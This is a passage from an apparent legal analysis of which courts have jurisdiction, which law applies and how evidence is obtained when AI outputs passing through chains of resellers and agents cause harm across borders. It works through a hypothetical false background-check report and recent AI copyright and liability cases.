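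In *Asahi* (1987), the Japanese company Asahi sold tyre valves to a Taiwanese manufacturer, which used them in inner tubes that it sold around the world. After a motorcycle accident in California, the Taiwanese company sued Asahi in a Californian court to make it share the cost. The US Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable for the Californian court to hear this claim, especially since the remaining dispute was between two foreign companies.

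The justices divided on whether Asahi had enough contact with California. Four thought a company must do more than sell a part it knows may end up in the state; it must also, for example, advertise there or design the part for that market. Four others thought Asahi had enough contact because it knew its valves regularly flowed into California. The ninth, Justice Stevens, saw no need to decide the point but suggested that Asahi's large volume of sales would probably be enough.

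The Court was still divided in *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011). An English company had sold metal-cutting machines through an American distributor, and one injured a worker in New Jersey. At most four of the machines had reached the state. Six justices rejected jurisdiction, but only four required the company to have targeted New Jersey in particular. The other two relied on the small number of sales and declined to set a broader rule, partly because they wanted to know more about how it would work for internet sales.

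The model company in the Nevada example can rely on both cases. It sold answers to a reseller in Singapore, and independent companies decided what to do with them and where. If a company could be sued wherever its customers' customers operated, even a small developer could face lawsuits in every state. The comparison is closest for a developer that releases an open-weight model, because people can run copies without its involvement, much as a valve maker loses control of its valves once it ships them.

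A company that sells access through an API keeps much more control. It receives every request, computes and charges for every answer, and can cut off a customer at any time. It can see a customer's billing location and the network the requests come from. Major model companies already publish lists of countries they serve and block customers elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit has treated some control over a product's final distribution as a reason for jurisdiction over online sellers. A claimant could argue that a company chose to do business in Nevada if it could have refused customers there and did not.

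This argument is convincing for direct customers but much less convincing for a chain. The model company sees the reseller's account and network address, not those of the recruitment agency or the employer. To learn more, it would have to search the prompts for clues or demand its resellers' customer lists. It could require resellers to report the countries they serve, but it would not know where each answer went. Even a prompt mentioning an employer in Nevada would show only that the company knew of the connection to Nevada, which was not enough in *Walden*.

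A claimant would often do better to rely on *Ford*. If the model company advertises in Nevada and sells the same model to many businesses there, she could argue that her claim relates to that business, even though this answer reached her through Singapore. In *Ford*, too, other people had brought the cars into the two states. The company could reply that a model it sells through an API is a different product once a reseller and two agents have changed its settings and output. A developer with few customers in Nevada would have a good defence under *Asahi*, but a large developer probably should not count on it.

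### Court decisions about AI companies

Canadian courts have issued some of the clearest recent rulings. In *Toronto Star v. OpenAI* (2025), news publishers sued in Ontario, alleging that ten OpenAI companies had copied their articles to train models and breached their websites' terms of use. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or leave it to American courts.

Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, explains that the judge looked for recognised connections between Ontario and the dispute. The judge found that some of the companies carried on business there by collecting material from Canadian websites and selling services to local users. The publishers also had an arguable case that the companies had infringed copyright and made contracts in Ontario. She kept six companies in the case and dismissed the claims against the other four. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction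 Motion)*, a page by the publishers' lawyers, names the six, which include OpenAI Inc. and OpenAI OpCo LLC. A claimant therefore can't treat a corporate group as one defendant, and should find out what each company did.

Sookman thinks the judge relied too heavily on online activity. He cites later Supreme Court of Canada decisions that, on his reading, require a company to have a physical presence in a province to count as carrying on business there. The Ontario Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). By then, publishers had brought a similar case against Anthropic, as CP24's *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026) reports.

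Eleven days after the appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court struck out four authors' copyright class action against Meta. The court did so because Meta had copied the books and trained its Llama models in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Similar cases continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

The two results are compatible because the courts decided different questions. The Ontario courts decided that they had jurisdiction over OpenAI and expressly left open whether Canadian copyright law covers what it did. The Federal Court found that the law did not cover Meta's conduct.

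The OpenAI ruling helps the applicant more against companies that deal directly with people in her country. OpenAI had collected material in Canada and sold services to Canadians. The Californian company in the example may do the same in Belgium, but this report reached it through a Singapore reseller and did not involve its Belgian customers.

### Whom a forum clause binds

Most API terms contain a *forum clause*, which names the court that will hear disputes. Courts usually enforce these clauses between businesses. Under Article 25 of Brussels I bis, an EU court that the parties have validly chosen has jurisdiction wherever they are domiciled, and normally no other EU court does. The Court of Justice has accepted that a business can agree to a forum clause by clicking to accept terms that it can save and print.

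Suppose the Californian company's terms name the courts of San Francisco. The clause binds the Singapore reseller, which accepted the terms when it opened its account. It does not automatically bind the Indian firm, which agreed only to the reseller's terms. In *Refcomp* (2013), an Italian company made compressors that other companies built into air-conditioning units and sold on. When the compressors failed, the manufacturer tried to enforce its forum clause against the final buyer's insurer. The Court of Justice held that it could not unless the final buyer had actually agreed to the clause.

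The applicant never accepted any company's API terms, so a clause in them cannot force her to sue in San Francisco. American courts sometimes bind people who did not sign a contract, but mainly those closely involved in it, such as a signatory's parent company, and those who claim its benefits. If she claimed that the reseller's contract with the Californian company entitled her to an accurate report, she might therefore have to accept its forum clause too.

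Agents make consent harder to assess. If the Indian firm's agent opens an account with a new search service and accepts the terms, the rules on automated contracts would probably bind the firm. It is less clear whether the firm is bound if the agent merely uses a website that has terms somewhere on it. In the Ontario case, the judge found it arguable that OpenAI had accepted the publishers' terms by scraping their sites. Sookman objects that she did not explain how an automated program's visit shows acceptance. His objection has some force, but a company that imposes similar terms on its own users can hardly claim that it didn't think to look for them.

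Because each contract can name a different court, one false report can lead to several lawsuits. If a French court orders the London agency to pay the applicant, the agency may have to go to a London court to claim its indemnity from the Indian firm, and the firm may have to sue the reseller in Singapore. The later courts may hear new evidence and reach different conclusions about who caused the error.

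### The applicant's options

The table shows the most that each court could award if the applicant proved her whole loss.

| Court | Defendant | Ground of jurisdiction | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Any company whose processing the GDPR covers | She lives there (Article 79) | €60,000, for GDPR claims |
| Belgium | Companies outside the EU | Damage in Belgium | €40,000, or nothing if the loss is indirect |
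| France | Employer | Domicile | €60,000 |
| France | Companies outside the EU | Joined to the claim against the employer | €60,000 |
| France | Companies outside the EU | Only damage in France | Probably €20,000 |
| England | Recruitment agency | Based there | €60,000 |
| California | Model company | At home there | €60,000 |

She could also sue the Indian firm in India and the reseller in Singapore for the full amount. In England, she could ask permission to add the Indian firm as a "necessary or proper party" to her claim against the agency. But if she sued for defamation, she would have to show that England was clearly the most appropriate place to sue a firm based abroad.

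English and Californian courts can also decline a case if a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable, a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The Californian company would probably ask for this, since the applicant, the employer and most of the witnesses are in Europe. An EU court that has jurisdiction under Brussels I bis generally can't refuse a case for that reason.

Belgium is the most convenient choice if she can show that the GDPR covers the agency and the Indian firm. If that is doubtful, she could sue in France, where the claim against the employer gives the court a secure basis for jurisdiction and may let her bring in the others. She could not, however, sue the employer merely to bring the other companies before a French court. The Californian company is the hardest to bring before a European court, because it may fall outside the GDPR and its link to the employer's decision is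 weak. She could sue it in California, but she would first need evidence that its model wrote the false statement.

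## Working out which country's law the court applies

A French court that hears the applicant's case may have to decide part of it under Belgian, English or Indian law. Every court chooses the applicable law using its own country's *conflict-of-laws rules*. The court first classifies the claim, for example as breach of contract or defamation. Each class has its own connecting factor, such as the place of damage, which identifies the country whose law applies.

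### Why the classification matters

The applicant could bring several kinds of claim over the same false report. If she registered with the London agency, passing on an unchecked allegation might breach her contract with it. The report might also be defamatory, break data protection law, or result from negligence or a defective product. EU courts give the categories of claim in EU regulations an EU-wide meaning, so she can't choose a category just by naming it.

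How the court classifies a claim can decide the case. Under French law, a defamation claim usually expires three months after the statement, while most other civil claims last five years. Calling a defamation claim negligence would probably not help the claimant, because French courts generally don't let claimants avoid the shorter deadline that way.

Product liability is the least promising class for her. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice, not the newspaper. The Indian firm could argue the same about its report. She could reply that the defect was in the software that wrote it, and the EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product.

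### Contracts

EU courts use the Rome I regulation for contracts, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law of any country, even one with no connection to their deal. If the Californian company's API terms name Californian law, that law normally governs its disputes with the Singapore reseller, even if a forum clause sends those disputes to a court in another country.

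If the parties chose no law, Article 4 usually applies the law of the country where the service supplier is based. Indian law would therefore govern the background-check contract between the London agency and the Indian firm, wherever the servers were and even though two agents concluded the contract.

Consumers get more protection under Article 6. If a trader directs its business at a consumer's country, a clause naming foreign law cannot take away the compulsory protections of the consumer's home law. A Belgian who subscribes to such a trader's chatbot for personal use would keep the compulsory protections of Belgian law even if the terms name Californian law.

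### Torts

The Rome II regulation covers most claims that don't depend on a contract. Article 4 contains three rules:

- *Place of damage:* the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted and wherever indirect consequences follow.
- *Common residence:* if the claimant and the defendant are based in the same country, that country's law applies instead.
- *Closer connection:* if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, that country's law replaces both. An existing contract between the parties can create such a connection.

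The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025), its first general review of Rome II, found few problems with the place-of-damage rule. But it listed open questions about financial loss, harm in many countries and torts with several parties, all of which are likely in a chain of agents.

Article 5 sets a separate rule for defective products. If the parties are based in different countries, the court applies the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the product was on sale there. If it was not, the court considers the country where the product was acquired and then the country where the damage occurred, subject to the same condition. If the producer could not reasonably have foreseen sales in the country selected, the law of the producer's own country applies. The court can again depart from the result if the case is manifestly more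 closely connected with another country.

Fossati observes in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* that a developer whose software anybody can download will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee sales in a particular country. If AI is built into another product, it is unclear whether the AI itself must be on sale in the country or whether it is enough that the finished product is. A model company that sells only to a reseller would face the same uncertainty.

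Seven EU countries, including France but not Belgium, apply a 1973 Hague convention to product claims instead of Article 5. Fossati notes that the convention doesn't mention intangible products, so it may not cover software. If it does, the applicable law could depend on which country's court hears the case. Suppose the applicant sues the Californian company over a defective model, and the damage occurred in France. A Belgian court would apply Belgian law if the model was on sale in Belgium. A French court would apply Californian law unless she based her claim on French law, because the convention applies French law by default only if the case has a further link to France, such as her living there.

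### Defamation and privacy

Rome II excludes claims for violations of privacy and "rights relating to personality, including defamation". When the EU negotiated the regulation, governments could not agree on a connecting factor, partly because their countries balance reputation against free speech differently. Each country therefore uses its own rule:

- *Belgium:* the claimant can choose between the law of the country where the harmful act took place and the law of the country where the damage occurred. She can't rely on the place of damage if the defendant shows that damage there was unforeseeable.
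- *France:* the courts have developed their own rule, which broadly looks for the country most closely connected with the harmful event.
- *England:* English law applies to a statement published in England. If somebody published it abroad, the claim must normally succeed under both English law and the law of that place.

The exclusion may apply even if the applicant sues the Indian firm for negligence. If she claims that a false statement ruined her reputation, a court could decide that this is a defamation claim in substance and that Rome II doesn't apply.

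In a claim under the GDPR, the court still needs national law to calculate the claimant's compensation, because the regulation has no rules for doing so. Many lawyers think such claims also fall within the privacy exclusion, in which case the court would choose the national law under its own country's rule.

In 2012, the European Parliament proposed a common rule that would have applied the law of the country where the most significant part of the loss occurred. If the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen substantial consequences there, the law of the defendant's home country would have applied. In its 2025 review, the European Commission found "a critical mass of arguments" for considering an amendment that would bring these claims into Rome II.

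There is still no draft. Tobias Lutzi, a law professor at Augsburg, expected the Commission to face the harder choice of which reforms to pursue in 2026, according to Conflict of Laws' *Crossroads in Private International Law webinar with Tobias Lutzi*. *Public consultation on jurisdiction rules and recognition and enforcement of judgments* (Celis, 2026) reports that the consultation the Commission opened that September concerns Brussels I bis, the regulation on jurisdiction. *EAPIL YRN 5th Research Project* (Codazzi, Eichmüller and Pasqua, 2026) describes an ongoing comparative study of the national rules.

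### Three difficult kinds of damage

Purely financial loss has no obvious location, and the Court of Justice has treated it differently in different cases. In *Kronhofer*, a judgment on jurisdiction, it held that an investor's damage occurred where the investment account was, not where the investor lived. In *Wunner*, decided in January 2026, a gambler living in Austria had lost money on the website of a Maltese company that lacked an Austrian licence, and he sued its two directors. The Court held that the damage occurred in Austria because he lived there (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Online games of chance*, 2026).

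The cases are easier to reconcile if the damage in *Wunner* was not really financial. *CJEU* (2026), a commentary on the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL) blog, explains that the Court treated the breach of the gambling ban as an interference with the player's interests. It adds that, read literally, this reasoning would treat online gambling differently from gambling in a casino. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Dice Roll*, the Court's adviser had distinguished the cases on another ground: *Kronhofer* concerned agreed asset management, whereas *Wunner* concerned the supply of an illegal service to a consumer.

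The applicant could argue from *Wunner* that a false report harms her interests where she lives. The employer would answer that she lost a job in Lyon, and that no Belgian ban like the Austrian one protected her. The employer's argument is somewhat better, but it does not limit her claim to her French losses. If a court decides that the direct damage occurred in France, French law governs the whole €60,000, including the €40,000 that followed in Belgium.

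If an AI output causes direct damage in several countries, the court applies each country's law to the damage there. Suppose a careless error in an AI forecast costs 300 people in France and 300 in Germany €1,000 each, and none of them has a contract with the AI's developer. If the damage occurred where they live, the French group could claim €300,000 if it proves fault, because French law compensates financial loss caused by negligence. The German group might recover nothing, because German law usually doesn't compensate such loss without a contract.

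In a joint lawsuit, the court still has to locate the damage separately for each victim. Some governments told the Commission that courts can group the claims by country. One government thought the closer-connection rule would normally solve the problem, since it can lead to a single law for all the victims. Either solution works for two countries, but proving 20 foreign laws could cost more than the claims are worth.

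Different laws can govern claims against two firms whose agents contributed to the same damage. Suppose a woman living in Belgium owns a holiday flat in Lyon. An agent run by a Belgian firm misreads the temperature there, and an agent run by an Indian firm relies on the reading and turns off the heating. The pipes burst and damage the flat. French law governs her claim against the Indian firm because the damage occurred in France, regardless of where either agent ran. Belgian law governs her claim against the Belgian firm because they are both based in Belgium, unless the court finds that the claim's closer connection with France is strong enough for French law to apply instead.

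Under Article 20, Belgian law governs whether the Belgian firm can recover a share from the Indian firm if the Belgian firm pays her in full, and French law governs whether the Indian firm can recover from the Belgian one if the Indian firm pays first. The court must also take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where each firm acted. The Indian firm could cite its compliance with Indian standards as evidence that it was careful, but this would not guarantee that it won.

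### Rules that override the chosen law

A country may regard some of its rules as so important to its public interests that its courts apply them whatever law otherwise governs the case. Lawyers call these *overriding mandatory rules*. In *Ingmar* (2000), a British sales agent had agreed with a Californian company that Californian law would govern their contract. The Court of Justice held that the agent could still claim the compensation that EU law guarantees such agents when their contracts end, because the agent had worked in the EU.

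Parts of the AI Act probably have the same effect. Suppose a contract governed by Singapore law requires a supplier to run software that infers employees' emotions at an office in Lyon. The Act has banned this since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A French court should refuse to order the supplier to do it, because otherwise the parties could remove the employees' protection by choosing another country's law.

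Cappiello, cited by Fossati, argues that EU courts should apply the AI Act in tort cases too, as overriding rules under Article 16 of Rome II. The argument has a good basis, because the Act protects safety and fundamental rights and defines its own territorial scope. But not all of its technical duties are necessarily crucial to the public interest. A court could use the Act to decide that a company broke a duty, but would still need the applicable national law to decide whether the breach entitles the claimant to compensation.

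Courts outside the EU do not have to treat the Act this way. If the applicant sued in San Francisco, the California court would use its own rules to decide how much weight to give the Act.

### How American courts choose

Each American state has its own conflict-of-laws rules. Many states apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. California uses *interest analysis*. The court first checks whether the competing laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own. If both states do, the court applies the law of the state whose policy would be undermined more if its law were not applied.

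In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage in Georgia had recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law required only one party's consent to the recording, but California law required everyone's. The California Supreme Court found that ignoring California's law would harm that state's interests more than applying it would harm Georgia's, so it applied California's law to future calls. It denied damages for past calls because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's law.

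The method lets a court consider each law's purpose, which a rule based on the place of damage doesn't. But companies in a chain would find the result harder to predict, especially if a court can apply one state's law to the future and give weight to another's for the past.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers only copying and other uses within that country. Under Article 8 of Rome II, a court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, and the parties can't agree to use a different law. If a company trains a model in the United States, a customer downloads it in England and users in Germany receive copied text from it, the laws of all three countries may apply to the same work.

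In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in England. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the model was trained or developed in the UK, and it abandoned its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining copyright question was whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully imported or dealt in.

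On 4 November 2025 the High Court decided that the model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't contain or store copies of the photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an "article" under UK law on secondary infringement, as Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) explains, which matters for models that companies distribute online. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal and confirmed that she had not ruled on the abandoned claims. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, the judgment will not settle whether training in the UK would have infringed copyright.

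A week after the High Court ruling, a Munich court reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued an Irish and an American OpenAI company over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts (CMS, *GEMA v OpenAI*, 2026; European Audiovisual Observatory). The court found infringement both in the answers and in the model itself, because it considered the memorised lyrics to be copies. It largely upheld GEMA's demands that OpenAI stop infringing, disclose information and pay damages.

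The court considered EU law clear enough to decide without asking the Court of Justice, although a Hungarian case about AI and copyright was already pending there. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) adds that the court rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. The OpenAI judgment was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

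That day the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The court barred Suno from copying six songs, including "Forever Young", or using them for training without permission, and ordered it to disclose related profits. This judgment isn't final either. Since German copyright law covers only acts in Germany, it is doubtful how far the ban can restrict training in the United States.

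These cases show why it helps claimants to identify the act they are suing over, as well as the model. A claim about training depends on where the copying happened, which the developer knows but the claimant often doesn't. A claim about an output can rely on a user in Germany having received the text, which is much easier to prove. It remains disputed whether the model itself is a copy, so possessing the same file could be lawful in London and unlawful in Munich.

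### Does any existing law fit?

Some scholars doubt that the present rules suit AI. They argue that the rules depend on places, but a chain may have developers in one country, servers in several others and an output that appears online everywhere. Fossati considers both Rome II and the 1973 convention unsuitable for choosing the law in cases of defective AI. It may be impossible to tell where a user acquired a free chatbot, or where an online system first caused harm, and without a clear location the rules cannot determine which country's law applies.

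Courts have to choose a law and have rules for doing so. People and companies are based somewhere, even if software isn't. In the heating example, the court needed to know where the pipes burst and where the parties were based, but it didn't need to locate the agents. Rome II also has universal application, so an EU court can apply the law of any country. The applicable law may give a claimant no compensation, but that is a defect in that law and does not mean that no law applies.

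This reply is convincing, but even if it is right, the answer can be hard to predict. Before *Wunner*, lawyers couldn't be sure where an online gambler's loss occurred, and they still can't be sure where an applicant's loss of earnings occurs. A company at the start of a chain can't list in advance the laws that might govern its output. Because of this uncertainty, victims may also have to pay for expert evidence on several foreign laws before anybody examines what went wrong.

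The European Commission concluded in its 2025 review that the time "may not yet be ripe" for AI-specific rules in Rome II. Most governments had little experience of such cases, and Rome II is deliberately neutral about technology. Waiting will give legislators real disputes to learn from. However, the questions about financial loss and about harm that occurs in many countries are not specific to AI, and the Commission could address them now.

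The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on these subjects, is also waiting. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists open questions about automated contracts: how to locate the parties, which connecting factors to use if the contract names neither a court nor a law, and how compulsory consumer protection limits the parties' choice. In March, HCCH's member states told its staff to keep monitoring AI and to report in 2027 (*Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The states will decide then whether to do more than monitor, so a treaty is years away at best.

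Fossati discusses more specific reforms. One would apply the law of the place where the damage had its "most significant impact", which would produce a single law but leave judges a lot of discretion. Another would apply the law of the defendant's home country, but several companies in a chain may be defendants. Fossati prefers the law of the country where the victim lives, because it gives one answer however many companies were involved. However, a company might have no way of knowing where the victim lives. Fossati also criticises the present product rule for favouring victims too much.

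Dan Svantesson, a law professor who writes on internet jurisdiction, would rely less on territory. Under a framework he proposed in 2015, a state should exercise jurisdiction only if it has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and if doing so is reasonable once other interests are weighed. This would rule out claims based only on a server's location. But several countries could meet all these conditions in the applicant's case, so a court would still need something like Fossati's rule to choose between their laws.

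### The law for each of the applicant's claims

The table assumes that she sues in Belgium and that the Belgian court has jurisdiction over each claim.

| Claim | Main defendant | How the court finds the law | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | London agency, if she registered with it | Rome I: the chosen law, otherwise the supplier's country | English law |
| Data protection | Agency and Indian firm | The GDPR, with national law for the amount | The GDPR and probably Belgian law |
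| Defamation | Agency and Indian firm | Belgium's national rule | Her choice between the place of the act and the place of damage |
| Careless recruitment, apart from the false statement | Employer in Lyon | Rome II | French law |
| Defective software | Californian company | Rome II, Article 5 | Belgian law, if the product was on sale there |

She has no copyright claim, because the report didn't copy any work of hers.

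If she has a contract with the agency, that contract could also affect which law governs a negligence claim against the agency. According to IMGL Magazine's (2026) account of *Wunner*, the Court of Justice said that an existing contract closely linked to the tort can be a reason to depart from the law of the place of damage. The court hearing her case could then apply English law to both claims, which would be simpler than applying a different country's law to each.

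For the defamation claim, she could choose Indian law because the Indian firm acted in India, but she would more likely choose the law of the place of damage. The firm could object that it didn't foresee damage in Belgium, but that objection would be weak if its own report gave her Brussels address. It could still argue that the damage occurred only in Lyon, which would leave her with French law and its short deadline. If the report reached the employer on 15 September 2026, that deadline would expire in mid-December, so she should file the defamation claim before then without waiting for the courts to settle which law applies.

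## Reaching a defendant, obtaining records and enforcing abroad

Even with the right court and law, a claimant has to notify the defendant, prove what its software did and collect the money. Each step is harder if the defendant is abroad, because a court's officers cannot act there. Some EU laws help by giving the claimant somebody inside the EU to deal with, and a few make that person pay.

### When the maker of a product is abroad

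The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes strict liability for damage from defective products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

Take the holiday flat in Lyon whose pipes burst after an AI agent turned off the heating. Suppose the agent is part of a heating controller that an Indian firm makes and sells in the EU. The owner could claim from these companies:

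1. *The manufacturer.* This is the Indian firm. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts. If a defective component caused the fault, such as another company's AI software, the component's maker is liable too, provided that the Indian firm built it in or agreed to its use.
2. *The importer and the authorised representative.* Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, the company that first brought the controller onto the EU market is liable alongside it. So is anyone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out specified tasks for it.
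3. *A fulfilment service.* This is a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. It is liable only if there is no importer or representative in the EU.
4. *A distributor, such as a shop.* It is liable only if the owner cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, and the shop fails to name one of them or its own supplier within a month of her request.
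5. *An online marketplace.* The distributor's rule applies to it, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the product.

The owner can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and no contract can reduce her rights. The list is less useful when a foreign company sells software directly over the internet. Nobody stores or posts anything, and there may be no importer, so the claimant would need to find a representative or an EU reseller that counts as a distributor.

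The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not treat information as a product, and it excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A manufacturer that can still update its software cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect appeared after the sale. Under the preamble, warnings do not make a defective product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would help a defendant less under the directive.

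The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult without access to the software. The directive therefore gives her some help:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, and must protect trade secrets.
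- If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Lacking a logging function that the law requires is one such breach.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
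- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of the technology's complexity, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose covers only the defendant, so if the decisive log belongs to a reseller the claimant has not sued, she needs another way to get it.

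A claimant also generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company until her country has passed legislation implementing it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive. Belgium had a draft, and France had not published one. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. The directive also has no rule on its territorial scope, as Fossati points out. A claimant benefits from it only if the conflict-of-laws rules make the law of an EU country apply.

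The directive does not help the applicant in Brussels. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of data that the victim did not use for work. The preamble expressly excludes claims based only on financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. If the rejection had caused a medically recognised depression, she could in principle have claimed the income she lost as a result. But the firm's software produced the report in September, before the new rules applied.

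A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). This limit will affect many victims of AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate AI liability rules.

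### Representatives in the EU

The AI Act and the GDPR both require some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but neither law makes the representative compensate victims for what the company did.

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative before it offers the model in the EU. Most open-source models are exempt. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. From December 2027, a foreign provider of a high-risk system will also have to appoint a representative, and authorities will be able to fine that representative for neglecting its tasks.

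An AI Act representative may have to pay compensation under the Product Liability Directive if the directive covers the damage. The directive's definition of an authorised representative includes anyone with a written mandate for specified tasks, and its preamble mentions those appointed under product safety legislation. Anyone offering to represent a foreign AI company should therefore ask for an indemnity or insurance.

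Article 27 of the GDPR requires foreign companies that fall under the services or monitoring test to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts occasional, low-risk processing, but not if the company handles data about criminal convictions on a large scale, as a background-check firm may well do. The European Data Protection Board considers the representative liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records and giving information to regulators.

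The English High Court reached a similar result in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021). An American company sold businesses access to a database for checking their customers, and the claimant objected to his profile in it. He sued the company's GDPR representative, and the court struck out the claim because the representative was not liable for the company's breaches.

| Law | Who needs a representative | Does the representative answer for the company's breach? |
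|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Foreign providers of general-purpose models now, and of high-risk systems from December 2027 | No, but it may be liable under the Product Liability Directive |
| GDPR | Foreign companies under the services or monitoring test | No |
| EU e-Evidence rules | Foreign online services within their scope | Yes, if the company ignores an order for data |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, but it covers representatives appointed under other laws | Yes, for the kinds of damage it covers |

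If the GDPR covers the Indian firm, the applicant can send the firm's representative a request for her data. It is doubtful whether she could also sue the firm by delivering the court papers to the representative. The safer route is the 1965 Hague Service Convention, under which a central authority in India delivers them. India does not accept service by post under the Convention, so delivery can take months.

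### Obtaining records for a civil case

A claimant can often get American records more easily than European ones. Section 1782 of the US judicial code allows a federal court to order a person or company in its district to produce documents for a foreign lawsuit. The claimant can apply before the lawsuit starts if she is seriously preparing it. According to Miller & Chevalier, the federal appeals court in New York has ruled that whether the foreign country's own rules would allow the request is only one factor in the decision. The applicant could therefore ask a court in San Francisco for the model company's log while preparing a case in Belgium, even if she never sues that company.

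In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. She rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports.

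In June 2026, however, a New York state judge blocked a request for one user's ChatGPT records. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) says the judge considered the records protected legal research for a lawsuit. That protection would not apply to a background check. The applicant should ask only for entries containing her name from a few days in September, because a narrow request is harder to refuse on grounds of privacy or cost.

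The Stored Communications Act, an American statute, could still stop her. It bars certain communication and computing services from disclosing the content of customers' communications, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas. It isn't settled whether the Act covers a company that runs a model through an API. If it does, she may need the consent of the company's customer, the Singapore reseller.

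To obtain records in Singapore and India, a French court could send a letter of request under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention. Many countries refuse broad requests for documents before trial, so the letter should describe the log entry precisely. The claimant could also apply directly to a Singapore court, which, like an English court, can order a company involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, to provide information that identifies the wrongdoer.

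### Orders in criminal investigations

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 gives the applicant no right to evidence, because it concerns requests by law enforcement. As Daskal (2026) explains in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, one part of the Act lets American authorities compel the providers it covers to hand over data wherever they store it. The other lets foreign governments make agreements with the United States that allow them to request data directly from American providers.

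*Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (2025) states that an American provider may commit a felony if it gives communications to a foreign government without such an agreement. Lawfare lists agreements in force with the UK and Australia, and notes that foreign requests may not target US persons. The EU has no agreement, and DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that political disputes in 2026 froze the EU's negotiations with the United States.

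The EU's own e-Evidence rules have applied since 18 August 2026. A judge or prosecutor in one EU country can now send an order directly to a provider's office or representative in another. The main terms, as Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, set them out, are:

- *Time:* a provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if somebody's life or safety is in imminent danger.
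- *Preservation:* an authority can order a provider to keep data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30.
- *Reach:* the rules cover foreign providers with an EU establishment, many EU users or activities directed at an EU country. Where they store the data is irrelevant.
- *Penalties:* a fine can reach 2% of worldwide turnover, and the provider and its representative are jointly liable for it.

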